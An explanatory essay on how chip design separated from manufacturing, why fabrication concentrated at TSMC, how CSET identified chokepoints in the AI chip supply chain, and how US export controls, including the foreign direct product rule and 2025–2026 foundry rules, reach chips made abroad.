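# The Fabless-Foundry Split in Semiconductors and Chokepoints in the AI Chip Supply Chain

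## How chip design separated from chip manufacturing

Two kinds of company divide the work of producing most advanced computer chips. A fabless firm, such as Nvidia or AMD, designs and sells chips but owns no factory. A foundry, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), owns the factories, known as fabs, and makes chips to other firms' designs. Until the mid-1980s, almost every chip came from an integrated device manufacturer (IDM), a firm that designs, makes and sells its own chips, as Intel long did.

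Artificial intelligence has made this arrangement a matter of public policy. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all design AI chips, which are processors specialised for the calculations of AI systems. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's supply, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. US export controls rely on this concentration and on similar ones further up the supply chain. The concentration at TSMC results from the cost of a fab and the number of customers needed to fill it.

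### From design to finished chip

A chip begins as code that describes what the circuit should do. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the code into a layout, a map of the geometric shapes that will become transistors and wires. Designing the most advanced processors takes hundreds of engineers years. *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?*, a chapter by Yeung, Huang and Xing in the *Global Value Chain Development Report 2023*, puts the cost of designing one 5 nm chip in 2020 at more than $540 million. "5 nm" is the name of a node, a generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means a newer and denser process, and the newest nodes in mass production at any time are called the leading edge.

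The next stage is fabrication. The fab uses the layout to make a set of masks, which work like stencils, and prints the pattern layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Between printings, machines deposit material, etch it away and clean the surface. The process has roughly 400 to 1,400 steps and takes twelve weeks on average. Packaging and testing then involve cutting the wafer into separate dies, mounting each die in a casing with electrical contacts, and checking that it works. This stage needs less capital and more labour than fabrication, and chip firms often leave it to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, such as Amkor.

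At an IDM, one company does the design and the fabrication, and usually much of the packaging and testing as well. For the other arrangement, take Nvidia's B200, a data-centre processor of the Blackwell generation released in 2024. Nvidia's engineers design it. TSMC fabricates its two large processor dies on a refined version of the 5 nm node. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for chips of this kind, stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins memory and processor dies closely in one package, a step known as advanced packaging. (All three memory makers are IDMs. In memory the old model never gave way.)

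It is harder to identify which companies carry out the remaining steps for a single chip. Nvidia's *Business*, the company description in its February 2026 annual filing, lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. These are electronics manufacturers more than specialist OSAT companies, which makes sense because Nvidia sells much of its data-centre hardware as modules or complete server racks.

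### A design becomes a file

Chip design could separate from manufacturing only once designers no longer had to work close to the fabrication line, as they more or less did for a long time. Before electronic design automation (EDA) tools, designers cut mask patterns by hand from rubylith, a red plastic film, while keeping the logic of the whole chip in their heads, according to *Semiconductor History being made in the 1980's* (Hutcheson, 2017). Software took over that work and freed them from having to fabricate the wafer themselves.

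Standard design rules also helped separate design from manufacturing. A fab publishes limits such as the narrowest wire it can print reliably, the smallest gap it can leave between two wires, and the overlap it needs where one layer meets the next. A layout within those limits should print correctly, so the designer needs to know little about temperatures or etching gases. EDA software checks the layout against the rules, and the designer then sends it to the fab as a file.

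Carver Mead, a researcher at Caltech, argued in the late 1970s that firms could separate chip design from process technology. Morris Chang, who later founded TSMC, read Mead's work while he was an executive at Texas Instruments. In SEMI's 2007 *Oral History Interview*, Chang recalled that Mead had not advocated a company that only manufactured chips, but that the idea followed from his argument.

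### Renting from competitors

In the early 1980s, a small company could design a chip without being able to make one. SemiWiki, an industry website, puts the cost of starting a semiconductor company then at $5–10 million without manufacturing and $50–100 million with it. The first fabless firms therefore bought capacity in other companies' fabs. Xilinx, founded in 1984, hired Seiko Epson in Japan and later added AMD as a second supplier. Cyrix, which designed microprocessors, relied on Texas Instruments and the European firm SGS-Thomson.

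These suppliers were IDMs that also sold their own chips. According to Hutcheson, they rented out capacity in slumps and stopped making customers' products as soon as the market recovered, because their own chips earned far more. Some copied their customers' designs and sold the copies. Fabless firms were therefore giving their designs, their most valuable property, to possible competitors with no guarantee of getting wafers in return.

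Chang moved to Taiwan in 1985 to run the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government-sponsored laboratory. Within weeks a minister, K. T. Li, gave him about four days to plan a new semiconductor company. Chang told SEMI that Taiwan had little strength in research, circuit design, sales or intellectual property, but some potential in manufacturing. He called a pure-play foundry, one that sells no chips of its own, the "least evil" choice because it would use that one strength and avoid most of the weaknesses.

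TSMC also answered the fabless firms' complaint. James Dykes, its first chief executive, told investors in a January 1988 speech that TSMC could have no designs or products of its own, and that its customers would in effect share the costs of manufacturing. *TSMC 30 Years Ago Today* (McLellan, 2018) reproduces parts of the speech. TSMC usually gets credit as the first pure-play foundry, though Yeung and colleagues trace the idea to Orbit Semiconductor, a small Californian company, in 1985.

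Until about 1991, TSMC relied largely on leftover orders from IDMs, which could withdraw them whenever they had room in their own fabs. It lost money in 1987 and 1990. The few fabless firms at the time mostly used Japanese manufacturers, which had better technology and had already earned their trust. The number of fabless firms then rose quickly, and TSMC grew with them.

Accounts of who funded TSMC conflict. James, in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*, gives the most exact division: 48.3% from the Taiwanese government's Development Fund, 27.5% from the Dutch electronics company Philips, and the rest from Taiwanese companies under government pressure. Dykes gave figures of 48% and 28% in 1988, and SemiWiki's history of the Philips connection matches them. Nenni (2012), in *A Brief History of TSMC*, puts the government's share at only 21%, and Hutcheson describes Philips's 28% as the largest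 contribution. The 48% figure is almost certainly right, because Dykes was running the company and gave the figure within a year of its founding. The state was therefore the largest founding shareholder, and Philips was the only foreign company willing to take a significant stake after Intel and Texas Instruments had declined. The fund's successor, the Executive Yuan's National Development Fund, still held 6.37% at the end of 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*.

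### How large the fabless firms became

Fabless firms took in $16.7 billion in 2000, or 7.6% of the semiconductor market, and $153 billion in 2020, or about a third of the market, according to figures compiled by Yeung and colleagues. TechInsights' *McClean Report June 2025* (2025) puts their share at half in 2024.

Those numbers are not fully comparable, because TechInsights counts only sales of integrated circuits, while Yeung and colleagues count all semiconductors, including simple components and sensors. The difference is modest, at 24% for TechInsights and 21% for Yeung and colleagues in 2010. On the narrower basis, Design & Reuse's *Fabless Suppliers Hold Record 34.8% Share of Global IC Sales* (2022) puts the fabless share at 34.8%, so the last jump is recent, and AI accounts for much of it. The ten largest fabless firms had revenue of more than $359.4 billion in 2025, up 44% in a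 year, according to TrendForce's *AI Compute Demand Drives 44% YoY Growth* (2026). TelecomLead's *AI Chip Boom Powers Fabless IC Growth as NVIDIA Extends Market Leadership*, which draws on the same research, puts Nvidia's revenue at $205.7 billion, or 57% of that total. Some of this revenue is for networking gear and whole systems, so the figure overstates Nvidia's chip sales.

Chip design is open to many firms. Chang guessed in 2007 that there were close to a thousand fabless companies in the world. Most are small, and a few now earn most of the money.

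### Why the factories ended up in so few hands

The rising cost of fabs put pressure on chip firms that still owned them, including AMD, whose co-founder Jerry Sanders told an industry forum in 1991 that "real men have fabs". A leading-edge fab cost about $200 million in 1983, about $400 million in 1990, $3 billion by 2001, and well over $20 billion by the early 2020s. In 2009 AMD became fabless by spinning off its factories as a new foundry, GlobalFoundries, with money from the government of Abu Dhabi. Yeung and colleagues credit the change with saving AMD from the brink of bankruptcy. Texas Instruments had taken a smaller step in 2007, when it announced that it would stop developing its own processes after 45 nm and rely on the Taiwanese foundries TSMC and UMC for later nodes.

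The arithmetic behind these decisions is short. Let F be a fab's fixed cost per year, Q the number of wafers it makes in that year, and v the variable cost of one more wafer. Then

average cost per wafer = F / Q + v

Yeung and colleagues estimate that a fab costing $20 billion to build costs about as much again to run over ten years. If the owner writes off the building and machines over five years, F is $4 billion a year. This example treats the running cost, $2 billion a year at full output, as wholly variable. McLellan gives the capacity of a modern fab as roughly 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year.

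| | One designer fills half the fab | Many designers fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Fixed cost per wafer | $13,333 | $6,667 |
| Variable cost per wafer | $3,333 | $3,333 |
| Average cost per wafer | $16,667 | $10,000 |

The designer with a private fab pays two-thirds more for the same wafer. The inputs are rough, and the capacity figure dates from 2018, when fabs were cheaper. Depreciating the fab over ten years instead of five would cut the extra cost to 50%. But much of the running cost is fixed, because a half-empty fab still needs most of its staff and all of its clean air. Accounting for this would raise the extra cost again.

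A foundry can also keep its fabs full more easily. One designer's orders rise and fall with the success of its products, but a foundry with hundreds of customers can give one firm's unused slots to another. McLellan recalls that people in the 1980s expected successful fabless firms to build their own fabs once they grew large enough, but none did.

Chip design also has high fixed costs, but they are specific to each product. A firm with a good idea for a chip can recover them from sales of that chip, and it would gain little from merging with a rival that designs unrelated chips. In manufacturing, each additional customer lowers costs for all the others. Separating design from manufacturing therefore allowed the number of design firms to grow, while pushing their orders towards the foundries that were already fullest.

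In August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7 nm process indefinitely and kept 14 nm and 12 nm as its most advanced nodes. AMD, its former parent, took its own 7 nm products to TSMC. GlobalFoundries had revenue of $6.2 billion that year, against TSMC's $31.1 billion. Pure-play foundries typically put 30 to 40% of revenue into capital spending, which would give GlobalFoundries perhaps $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year. McLellan estimated that a modern fab in 2018 cost forty times as much as TSMC's $220 million second fab, or nearly $9 billion. At that price, a leading-edge fab would have taken about four years of GlobalFoundries' capital budget, but less than one year of TSMC's. By 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still building fabs at the leading edge.

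A chipmaker needs experience as well as money, because a new fab full of the right machines may still produce mostly scrap. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it depends on thousands of small adjustments that engineers learn by running the line. In a process with 1,000 steps, only 37% of the dies survive if each step ruins one in a thousand, but 90% survive if each step ruins one in ten thousand. Chang had his first success at Texas Instruments in 1958, when he spent three months changing the recipe for one transistor line and raised its yield from practically zero to 25 or 30%.

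Running more wafers also gives a foundry more chances to learn, but the learning is slow. TSMC started about two nodes behind the IDMs and took about ten years to catch up with most of them. It still trailed Intel slightly in 2015, and moved ahead only after Intel had repeated setbacks below 10 nm.

Changing foundries is expensive for a chip designer. Designers can reuse the description of what the circuit does, but the layout depends on one foundry's design rules and the electrical behaviour of its transistors. Engineers have to redo the layout, replace licensed circuit blocks with versions for the new process, order new masks and test the result on real wafers, with each round taking about twelve weeks. This repeats only part of the original design work, but even part of a design that cost more than $540 million is expensive to redo, and the delay may do more harm than the expense. Designers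 who change foundries mostly do so when starting a new generation of chips. Samsung made most of Nvidia's gaming processors in the generation launched in 2020, and Nvidia moved to TSMC for the next generation in 2022.

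## How CSET located the chokepoints

TSMC's dominance of fabrication is one of several concentrations in the chip supply chain. In 2019, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, began to work out which of them the United States and its allies could use to limit China's access to advanced chips. They first had to show that AI needs such chips. CSET's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, makes that case, and companion papers cover the supply chain.

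### Why AI needs leading-edge chips

Khan and Mann argued that AI at scale needs chips that are both specialised and leading-edge. AI algorithms consist largely of identical, independent calculations. A general-purpose processor does these mostly in sequence, while an AI chip does many at once and uses less precise numbers, so each calculation takes fewer transistors. In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) estimated that this specialisation makes chips 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective for training AI systems. He estimated a further gain of 10 times or more from state-of-the-art manufacturing over a chip's three-year life, for a combined gain of 100 to 10,000 times. He defined "state of the art" broadly, as every node from 16 nm down, which covered about 8.5% of the world's fab capacity.

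The manufacturing gain is the less obvious one, because wafers at newer nodes cost much more. Khan and Mann modelled what a foundry would charge in 2020 for the same circuit at different nodes:

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass production began | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

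The circuit is a hypothetical processor with 90.7 billion transistors. At 5 nm it would be as large as Nvidia's P100, a data-centre chip from 2016, and 71.4 of them would fit on a wafer, according to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020). At 16 nm the same transistors need about six times the area, so a wafer holds only twelve. The wafer price rises by a factor of 4.3 and the number of chips by a factor of 6, which is why the price per chip falls by 28%. (No one could make the 16 nm version as a single chip. It would cover about 3,600 square millimetres, more than four times what a lithography tool can print in one piece.)

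Electricity use might make older chips unaffordable, though a saving of $93 on the chip itself would not. A circuit draws three times as much power at 16 nm as at 5 nm, according to the scaling estimates in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Suppose the 5 nm chip draws 250 watts and runs continuously for three years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity costs about $530, and the older chip's costs about $1,580. The difference is more than ten times the saving on the chip itself.

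The wafer prices are less certain than four-digit figures suggest. At every node the modelled price is almost exactly four times the value of the buildings and machines that one wafer uses up, so any error in the depreciation causes an error four times as large in the price. *Defying Moore* puts the cost of a 5 nm wafer at only 2.1 times that of a 12 nm one, half of Khan and Mann's ratio, which makes the newer node look even better. The model also uses what a chip costs its designer, but customers pay the designer's profit as well, so electricity is a smaller part of their bill. For a government that wants its own chips at any price, production cost is probably the right measure.

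### Could a 12 nm chip match a 5 nm one?

The researchers behind *Defying Moore* tested the premise by separating the two gains. They first asked how much a newer node speeds up AI work if the design stays the same. Some operations are limited by arithmetic, some by how fast memory delivers data (bandwidth), and some by waiting (latency). If r is the share of running time each kind takes, and s is how much faster it becomes, then

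speed-up = 1 / (r_arithmetic / s_arithmetic + r_bandwidth / s_bandwidth + r_latency / s_latency)

For work resembling a large language model, arithmetic accounts for 64% of the running time, memory bandwidth for 26% and latency for 10%. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster, because 6.7 times as much circuitry fits in the same area and runs at about twice the speed. Memory bandwidth does not change, since the memory is on separate chips. If latency improves by a factor of 2.6, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.044 + 0.26 + 0.038), or about 2.9. For a move from 12 nm to 5 nm, the speedup is at most 2.6. When the researchers compared the model with measurements on two generations of Nvidia chips, its predictions matched or exceeded the real gain on all six benchmark tasks, so it probably does not understate the gain from newer hardware.

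They then asked whether better design could make up the difference. They simulated a 12 nm chip called Galileo, which omits GPU parts that AI work does not need and moves data between its cores more efficiently. The simulated chip ran the benchmarks 1.4 times as fast as Nvidia's 5 nm H100 for inference (running a trained model) and 1.1 times as fast for training. It also did three to four times as much work per unit of energy.

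No one has built Galileo, so the comparison is between a simulation and the published performance of a working product. Galileo also performed worse than the H100 at training BERT, the benchmark closest to today's language models. The researchers attribute that result to the H100's use of less precise numbers, which a 12 nm chip could also use. They compared only single chips, and they acknowledge that software is a serious obstacle for any new design. Galileo would still need four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make in quantity.

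A more basic problem with using the result against CSET is that a firm able to build Galileo at 12 nm could build a faster version at 5 nm if it had access to that node. And 12 nm falls within Khan's definition of the state of the art, so the study is much stronger evidence against an export limit at 7 or 5 nm than against one at 16 nm. Still, Khan and Mann's claim that staying at the AI frontier without state-of-the-art chips was "virtually impossible" now looks too strong, because good design can offset part of the handicap of an older node.

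### Adding up the supply chain

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, mapped who supplies what, mostly with data from 2019. They divided the chain into segments and estimated how much of a chip's final value each one adds. A country's share of the whole chain is then

country's share = sum over segments of (segment's share of value × country's share of segment)

China's total comes out as follows. Core IP means ready-made blocks of circuit design that chip designers license.

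| Segment | Share of value | China's share of segment | China's contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 1.5% | under 1% | under 0.02 |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 4% | 0.10 |
| Fabrication equipment | 14.9% | 1% | 0.15 |
| Assembly and test equipment | 2.4% | 9% | 0.22 |
| Design | 29.8% | 5% | 1.49 |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 7% | 2.69 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 14% | 1.34 |
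| Total | 100% | | 6.0 |

The United States had 39% on the same measure. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Europe together had 53%.

These totals measure who earns the money, which is a poor guide to who can stop production. EDA software adds only 1.5% of the value, but chip designers can't do without it because no one can lay out billions of transistors by hand. American firms sold 96% of this software. Packaging and testing add six times as much value, but they give the United States little leverage over China, which has the world's second-largest outsourced assembly and test industry. Khan and colleagues thought that the United States arguably depended on China in this area.

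CSET defined a chokepoint as an item that advanced chip production requires and that only the United States and its allies produce. Tools that deposit copper electrochemically come only from the United States and Taiwan, but they do not clearly meet the first condition, because other tools can do some of the same work. Raw materials do not meet the second, because China is a strong producer.

In practice CSET also applied a third test: how long China would need to make the item itself. Only American firms make the laser systems that mark wafers with identification codes, a world market worth $500,000 in 2019. Khan and colleagues dismissed these systems as a chokepoint because China could easily develop the technology. They also expected memory-chip design to stop being a major chokepoint as Chinese firms expanded. These were the researchers' judgements and are more open to dispute than the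 market shares.

### The missing American foundry

A country's share of fabrication by company headquarters does not show whether it has leading-edge foundries or where the fabs are. American firms had 33% of fabrication, more than firms from any other country, but this included IDMs such as Intel and Micron, where a fabless firm could not have an advanced design made. The United States had no leading-edge foundry because GlobalFoundries had stopped at 12 nm. Only about 10% of the world's fab capacity was in the United States.

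The gap matters because logic chips, which perform calculations, come mainly from foundries. Foundries' logic fabs made up 28% of the world's total fab capacity and IDMs' made up 6%, so foundries held 82% of logic capacity. At 10 nm and below, TSMC, Samsung and Intel held virtually all capacity, which left Nvidia and AMD with two possible suppliers, both foreign. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, warned that if a crisis cut such firms off from foreign foundries, they could not produce their most advanced chips.

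China's position was even weaker. Its most advanced foundry, SMIC, could process about 6,000 wafers a month at 14 nm, an eighth of what a typical modern fab handles, and its yields were low.

### Why equipment came before chips

CSET's researchers recommended starting with restrictions on selling China the machines that make AI chips, rather than the chips themselves. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China could succeed in building advanced fabs only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it equipment. Without that equipment, China would have to keep importing chips, and the exporting countries could refuse particular buyers, such as the Chinese military, while selling to everyone else.

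Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, added that controlling chips first would do harm because Chinese customers cut off from foreign chips would turn to Chinese designers and fabs, giving those firms the income and practice they lacked. The firms could spend that income on foreign equipment, and after some years they would be able to make the chips that the controls were meant to withhold.

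Flynn's evidence was China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After US export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, the builders used a Chinese processor instead. Less than a year and a half later, by his account, the machine was the fastest in the world. The case supports his argument in part, because the controls redirected hundreds of millions of dollars from Intel to the Chinese industry. But a new chip typically takes about 18 months to go from finished code to working silicon, and the design work comes before that, so Chinese engineers had almost certainly begun theirs before the ban. TaihuLight is also a single case, and a government will pay for one prestigious machine in a way that commercial buyers of AI chips will not.

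The practical case for starting with equipment is stronger. Chips are small and sell in huge numbers, while a chipmaking tool can fill a room, is easily damaged, and is usually installed with the manufacturer's help. Khan knew of no case in which anyone in China had diverted such a tool to a forbidden use.

Such controls would cost the toolmakers revenue. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, listed how much of their revenue came from China: 30% at Applied Materials, 28% at Nikon, 18% at Tokyo Electron and 15% at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography tools. He also said firms might move their operations to countries without controls, as satellite makers had done.

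### Lithography

Khan's 2019 memo already called lithography the primary chokepoint. The other main types of equipment, which deposit material, etch it and inspect the result, came second. Lithography tools print the circuit pattern with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced tools use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm, and only ASML makes them. The next best, argon fluoride immersion tools, use 193 nm light and come only from ASML and Nikon. A fab needs EUV tools for mass production at 5 nm, and one of the two types between 28 nm and 7 nm.

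The ranking partly reflects how hard these tools are to copy. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts and cost more than $100 million at the time. China's most promising lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was reportedly working on a 28 nm immersion tool, but Chinese fabs were not yet using even its 90 nm tool for mass production. Other machines can draw equally fine patterns with an electron beam and no mask. They are far too slow for mass production but could make small batches of military chips, so Khan wanted controls on them as well.

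Lithography tools are also well suited to export controls. Each type serves a known range of nodes, so a government can pick a node and ban the tools that reach it. Many etching and deposition tools work across a wide range of nodes, so an official would have to ask what each buyer meant to make. A fab that cannot get the right lithography tool also has little reason to buy the rest of the production line.

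Khan thought controlling lithography alone was a weak approach because China could spend billions of dollars a year on that one problem and import everything else. He suggested controls on other equipment as insurance.

### Where to draw the line

A ban on equipment needs a cutoff. Khan's 2021 brief compared four, and for each one estimated how much more it would cost to compute with the best chips China could still make freely than with 5 nm chips:

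| Limit applies at and below | Cost of chips just outside the limit, relative to 5 nm | Projected equipment sales to China at stake, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | under 2 times | $0 |

A limit at 45 nm would not have removed the substantial capacity SMIC already had there, although it looks like the most powerful option. A limit at 5 nm would have cost the toolmakers nothing and achieved little. Khan thought a limit at 28 nm or 16 nm would be effective for longer.

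According to Epoch AI, the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that pace, a fivefold cost disadvantage is equivalent to being four years behind, and a thirteenfold one to more than six. Paying five times as much would be ruinous for a company competing on price, though a government could do it for the projects it cared about most. But these multiples date from 2021, and they grow as leading-edge chips improve and the limit stays fixed.

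### Who controls the chokepoint

The word "chokepoint" also has a history in international relations. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used "chokepoint effect" for a state's power to cut adversaries off from an international network through its authority over one of the network's central hubs. Khan's 2019 CSET memo cites their article in an endnote as one way to understand dependence on AI chips.

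Farrell and Newman's effect requires one state to have authority over the hub, whereas an item meets CSET's definition if the United States and its allies produce it between them, even if no American firm does. EUV and immersion lithography tools meet the definition, for example, although the United States makes neither. American and German firms supply parts for ASML's EUV machines, such as light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, and Khan wanted both governments to keep those parts from China too.

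The strongest chokepoint on CSET's list therefore depended on the Dutch and Japanese governments. In 2019 the Dutch government chose not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV tools to China. Khan wanted the Netherlands and Japan to block sales of immersion tools to China as well, but he thought the Dutch might refuse. If they did, he proposed that the United States and Japan lead controls on the other equipment, though he acknowledged that these would be more complicated and would probably not last as long.

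## How export controls reach chips made in foreign foundries

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese fabs can make, but a Chinese chip designer can send its design to TSMC, as Nvidia does. If the United States stops Nvidia from selling a chip in China, a Chinese fabless firm can design a similar one and order it from the same foundry. Khan identified this gap in January 2021. By then Chinese firms could already design chips for 7 nm, so controls on American designs alone would have done little to stop them.

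### Whose chip is it?

Khan set out three ways for governments to control a chip made in a foreign fab. The control can be based on the factory's home country (6A), the origin of its equipment and software (6B), or the origin of the circuit designs in the chip (6C).

Under option 6A, the countries with advanced fabs control what those fabs export. In 2021, agreement among the United States, Taiwan and South Korea would have been enough. Khan preferred this approach, but it fails if any of the three refuses to take part.

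Option 6B gives the decision to the countries that supply the fabs. The United States, which dominates EDA software and many kinds of chipmaking tools, can claim authority over any chip that a foreign fab makes with them. Khan called this the simplest and most powerful way to control AI chips, but he wanted governments to use it sparingly because it is hard to enforce abroad and imposes on allies. He also thought that threatening to use it might persuade those allies to adopt their own controls.

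Option 6C would work through the US de minimis rule, which covers a foreign-made product if enough of its value is controlled American content:

American share = value of controlled US content / value of the whole product

For chips going to China, the limit was 25% in most cases and zero for controlled chips other than memory. But the calculation left out technical data, including circuit designs, once they were part of a physical product. A $100 chip with $30 worth of controlled American design work and nothing else from the United States would therefore have an American share of zero instead of 30%. Khan suggested closing this loophole for certain chips. Even then, a chip that a Chinese firm had designed for itself would not be covered.

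### The foreign direct product rule

The United States extends its export controls to chips made in foreign foundries through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers goods that have never been in the United States if their makers used specified American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, administers the rule.

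The rule originally applied to a foreign chip only if its maker had used American inputs that were themselves under national security controls. In 2020 BIS broadened the rule for chips supplied to the Chinese electronics company Huawei. Any fab, anywhere, now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips made with American equipment, software or technical data, even if those inputs could be bought freely. TSMC complied, which Khan took as proof that the method worked, since no advanced fab could operate without American equipment.

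In October 2022 BIS extended the method from one customer to a whole class of chips. Suppose TSMC makes a processor in Taiwan for a Chinese designer. The rule then works in four steps:

1. BIS asks how TSMC made the chip. The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant, or a major component of it, is. One American machine on the production line can be enough.
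2. The chip's performance decides whether it belongs to the controlled class.
3. The destination decides whether TSMC needs a licence. In 2022 that meant China, and BIS later added other countries.
4. If the answer is yes each time, TSMC must have a licence from BIS before it ships the chip.

The second step uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

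The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just above the threshold. The 2022 rule covered only chips that also had a fast connection to other chips. BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023 after it learned that some chips outside them could train AI models almost as well as the chips they covered (BIS, 2025).

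These controls were broader than the ones Khan had recommended. He wanted governments to deny advanced chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military, but to allow sales to other buyers. This was partly because he thought a broad ban would cost American chipmakers far more than Chinese subsidies could, and he feared the damage would be irreparable. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state gave its own industry about $15 billion a year. The October 2022 threshold instead applied to every buyer in China, so advanced chips for an online retailer needed a licence just as chips for a weapons laboratory did.

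Khan's version would have been difficult to enforce, because a civilian buyer can easily pass on something as small as a chip. The 2022 threshold also did not cover chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers, so most of the trade Khan wanted to protect could continue. BIS moved partway towards his position in January 2026, when it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China (BIS, 2026).

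### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

A performance threshold works only if the foundry knows what it is making. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, even though the Huawei rule should have ended such supplies four years earlier. TSMC had made dies of this kind for another Chinese designer.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies, a figure he got from government officials. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses two dies, so even two million would be enough for about a million processors, before any losses in packaging.

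The case shows how little a foundry may know about its customers' chips. The foundry knows which node it is using, but it normally relies on the designer to tell it what the chip can do. BIS explained in January 2025 that contracts can forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and that the chip's performance cannot readily be determined from the file. Another company may also do the packaging, which can combine several modest dies into one powerful processor.

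BIS had tried to address this in 2023 by publishing warning signs. One was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, which a foundry had to investigate whatever its customer said about performance. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, but an AI chip that leaves out parts of a general-purpose GPU can match its performance with fewer. BIS later acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed its performance threshold, and that the warning sign did not help foundries with them.

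### Restricted until shown otherwise

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof with its foundry due diligence rule, which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made on a 16 or 14 nm process, or a newer one, is a restricted AI chip for data centres. They need a licence to ship the chip anywhere unless they can overcome the presumption. BIS based the rule on facts that the companies could verify themselves. The foundry knows the node, and it can establish the transistor count with the packaging company.

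The rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption. The first depends on who designed the chip, and the other two on a check of the finished product:

| How to overcome the presumption | January 2025 rule | For Chinese designers since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as authorised | Open, but no mainland Chinese firm has approval | No change |
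| The foundry checks the chip itself | Open | Closed |
| An approved OSAT company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Open | Closed |

Approved designers are companies that have applied to BIS and passed a government review. They include Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

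Authorised designers have a provisional status, which spares most companies in allied countries from waiting for a decision. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country that BIS places in its most trusted groups. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent company can be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The designer must also give the foundry information about itself and its orders, which the foundry passes to BIS in quarterly reports. These reports let BIS look for suspicious patterns among newer customers, which it considers more likely to divert chips.

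The rules for provisional status were due to tighten in April 2026, but BIS (2026) postponed the change to 31 December. After that date, only companies that have applied for approval can count as authorised, and only for 180 days.

Smaller chip designers without approval mostly relied on checks by foundries and packaging companies, according to *US closes "fast track" for AI chips routed through Southeast Asia* (Lee, 2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. BIS had approved 24 packaging and testing companies (OSATs) to do these checks, six of them Korean.

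The limit of 30 billion transistors is a third of the transistor count of the processor Khan and Mann modelled. At 16 nm, a die with 30 billion transistors would cover about 1,200 square millimetres, which is more than a lithography tool can print in one piece, so the limit matters only for packages that combine several dies. At 7 or 5 nm, the limit also restricts single dies, but a chip below it can still do useful AI work.

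### What changed in November 2026

BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

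BIS (2026) presented the measure as a way to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely through data centres in third countries, a loophole Khan had described in 2021. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 Nvidia H200 chips) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that data centres already providing this much must obtain a licence within 90 days.

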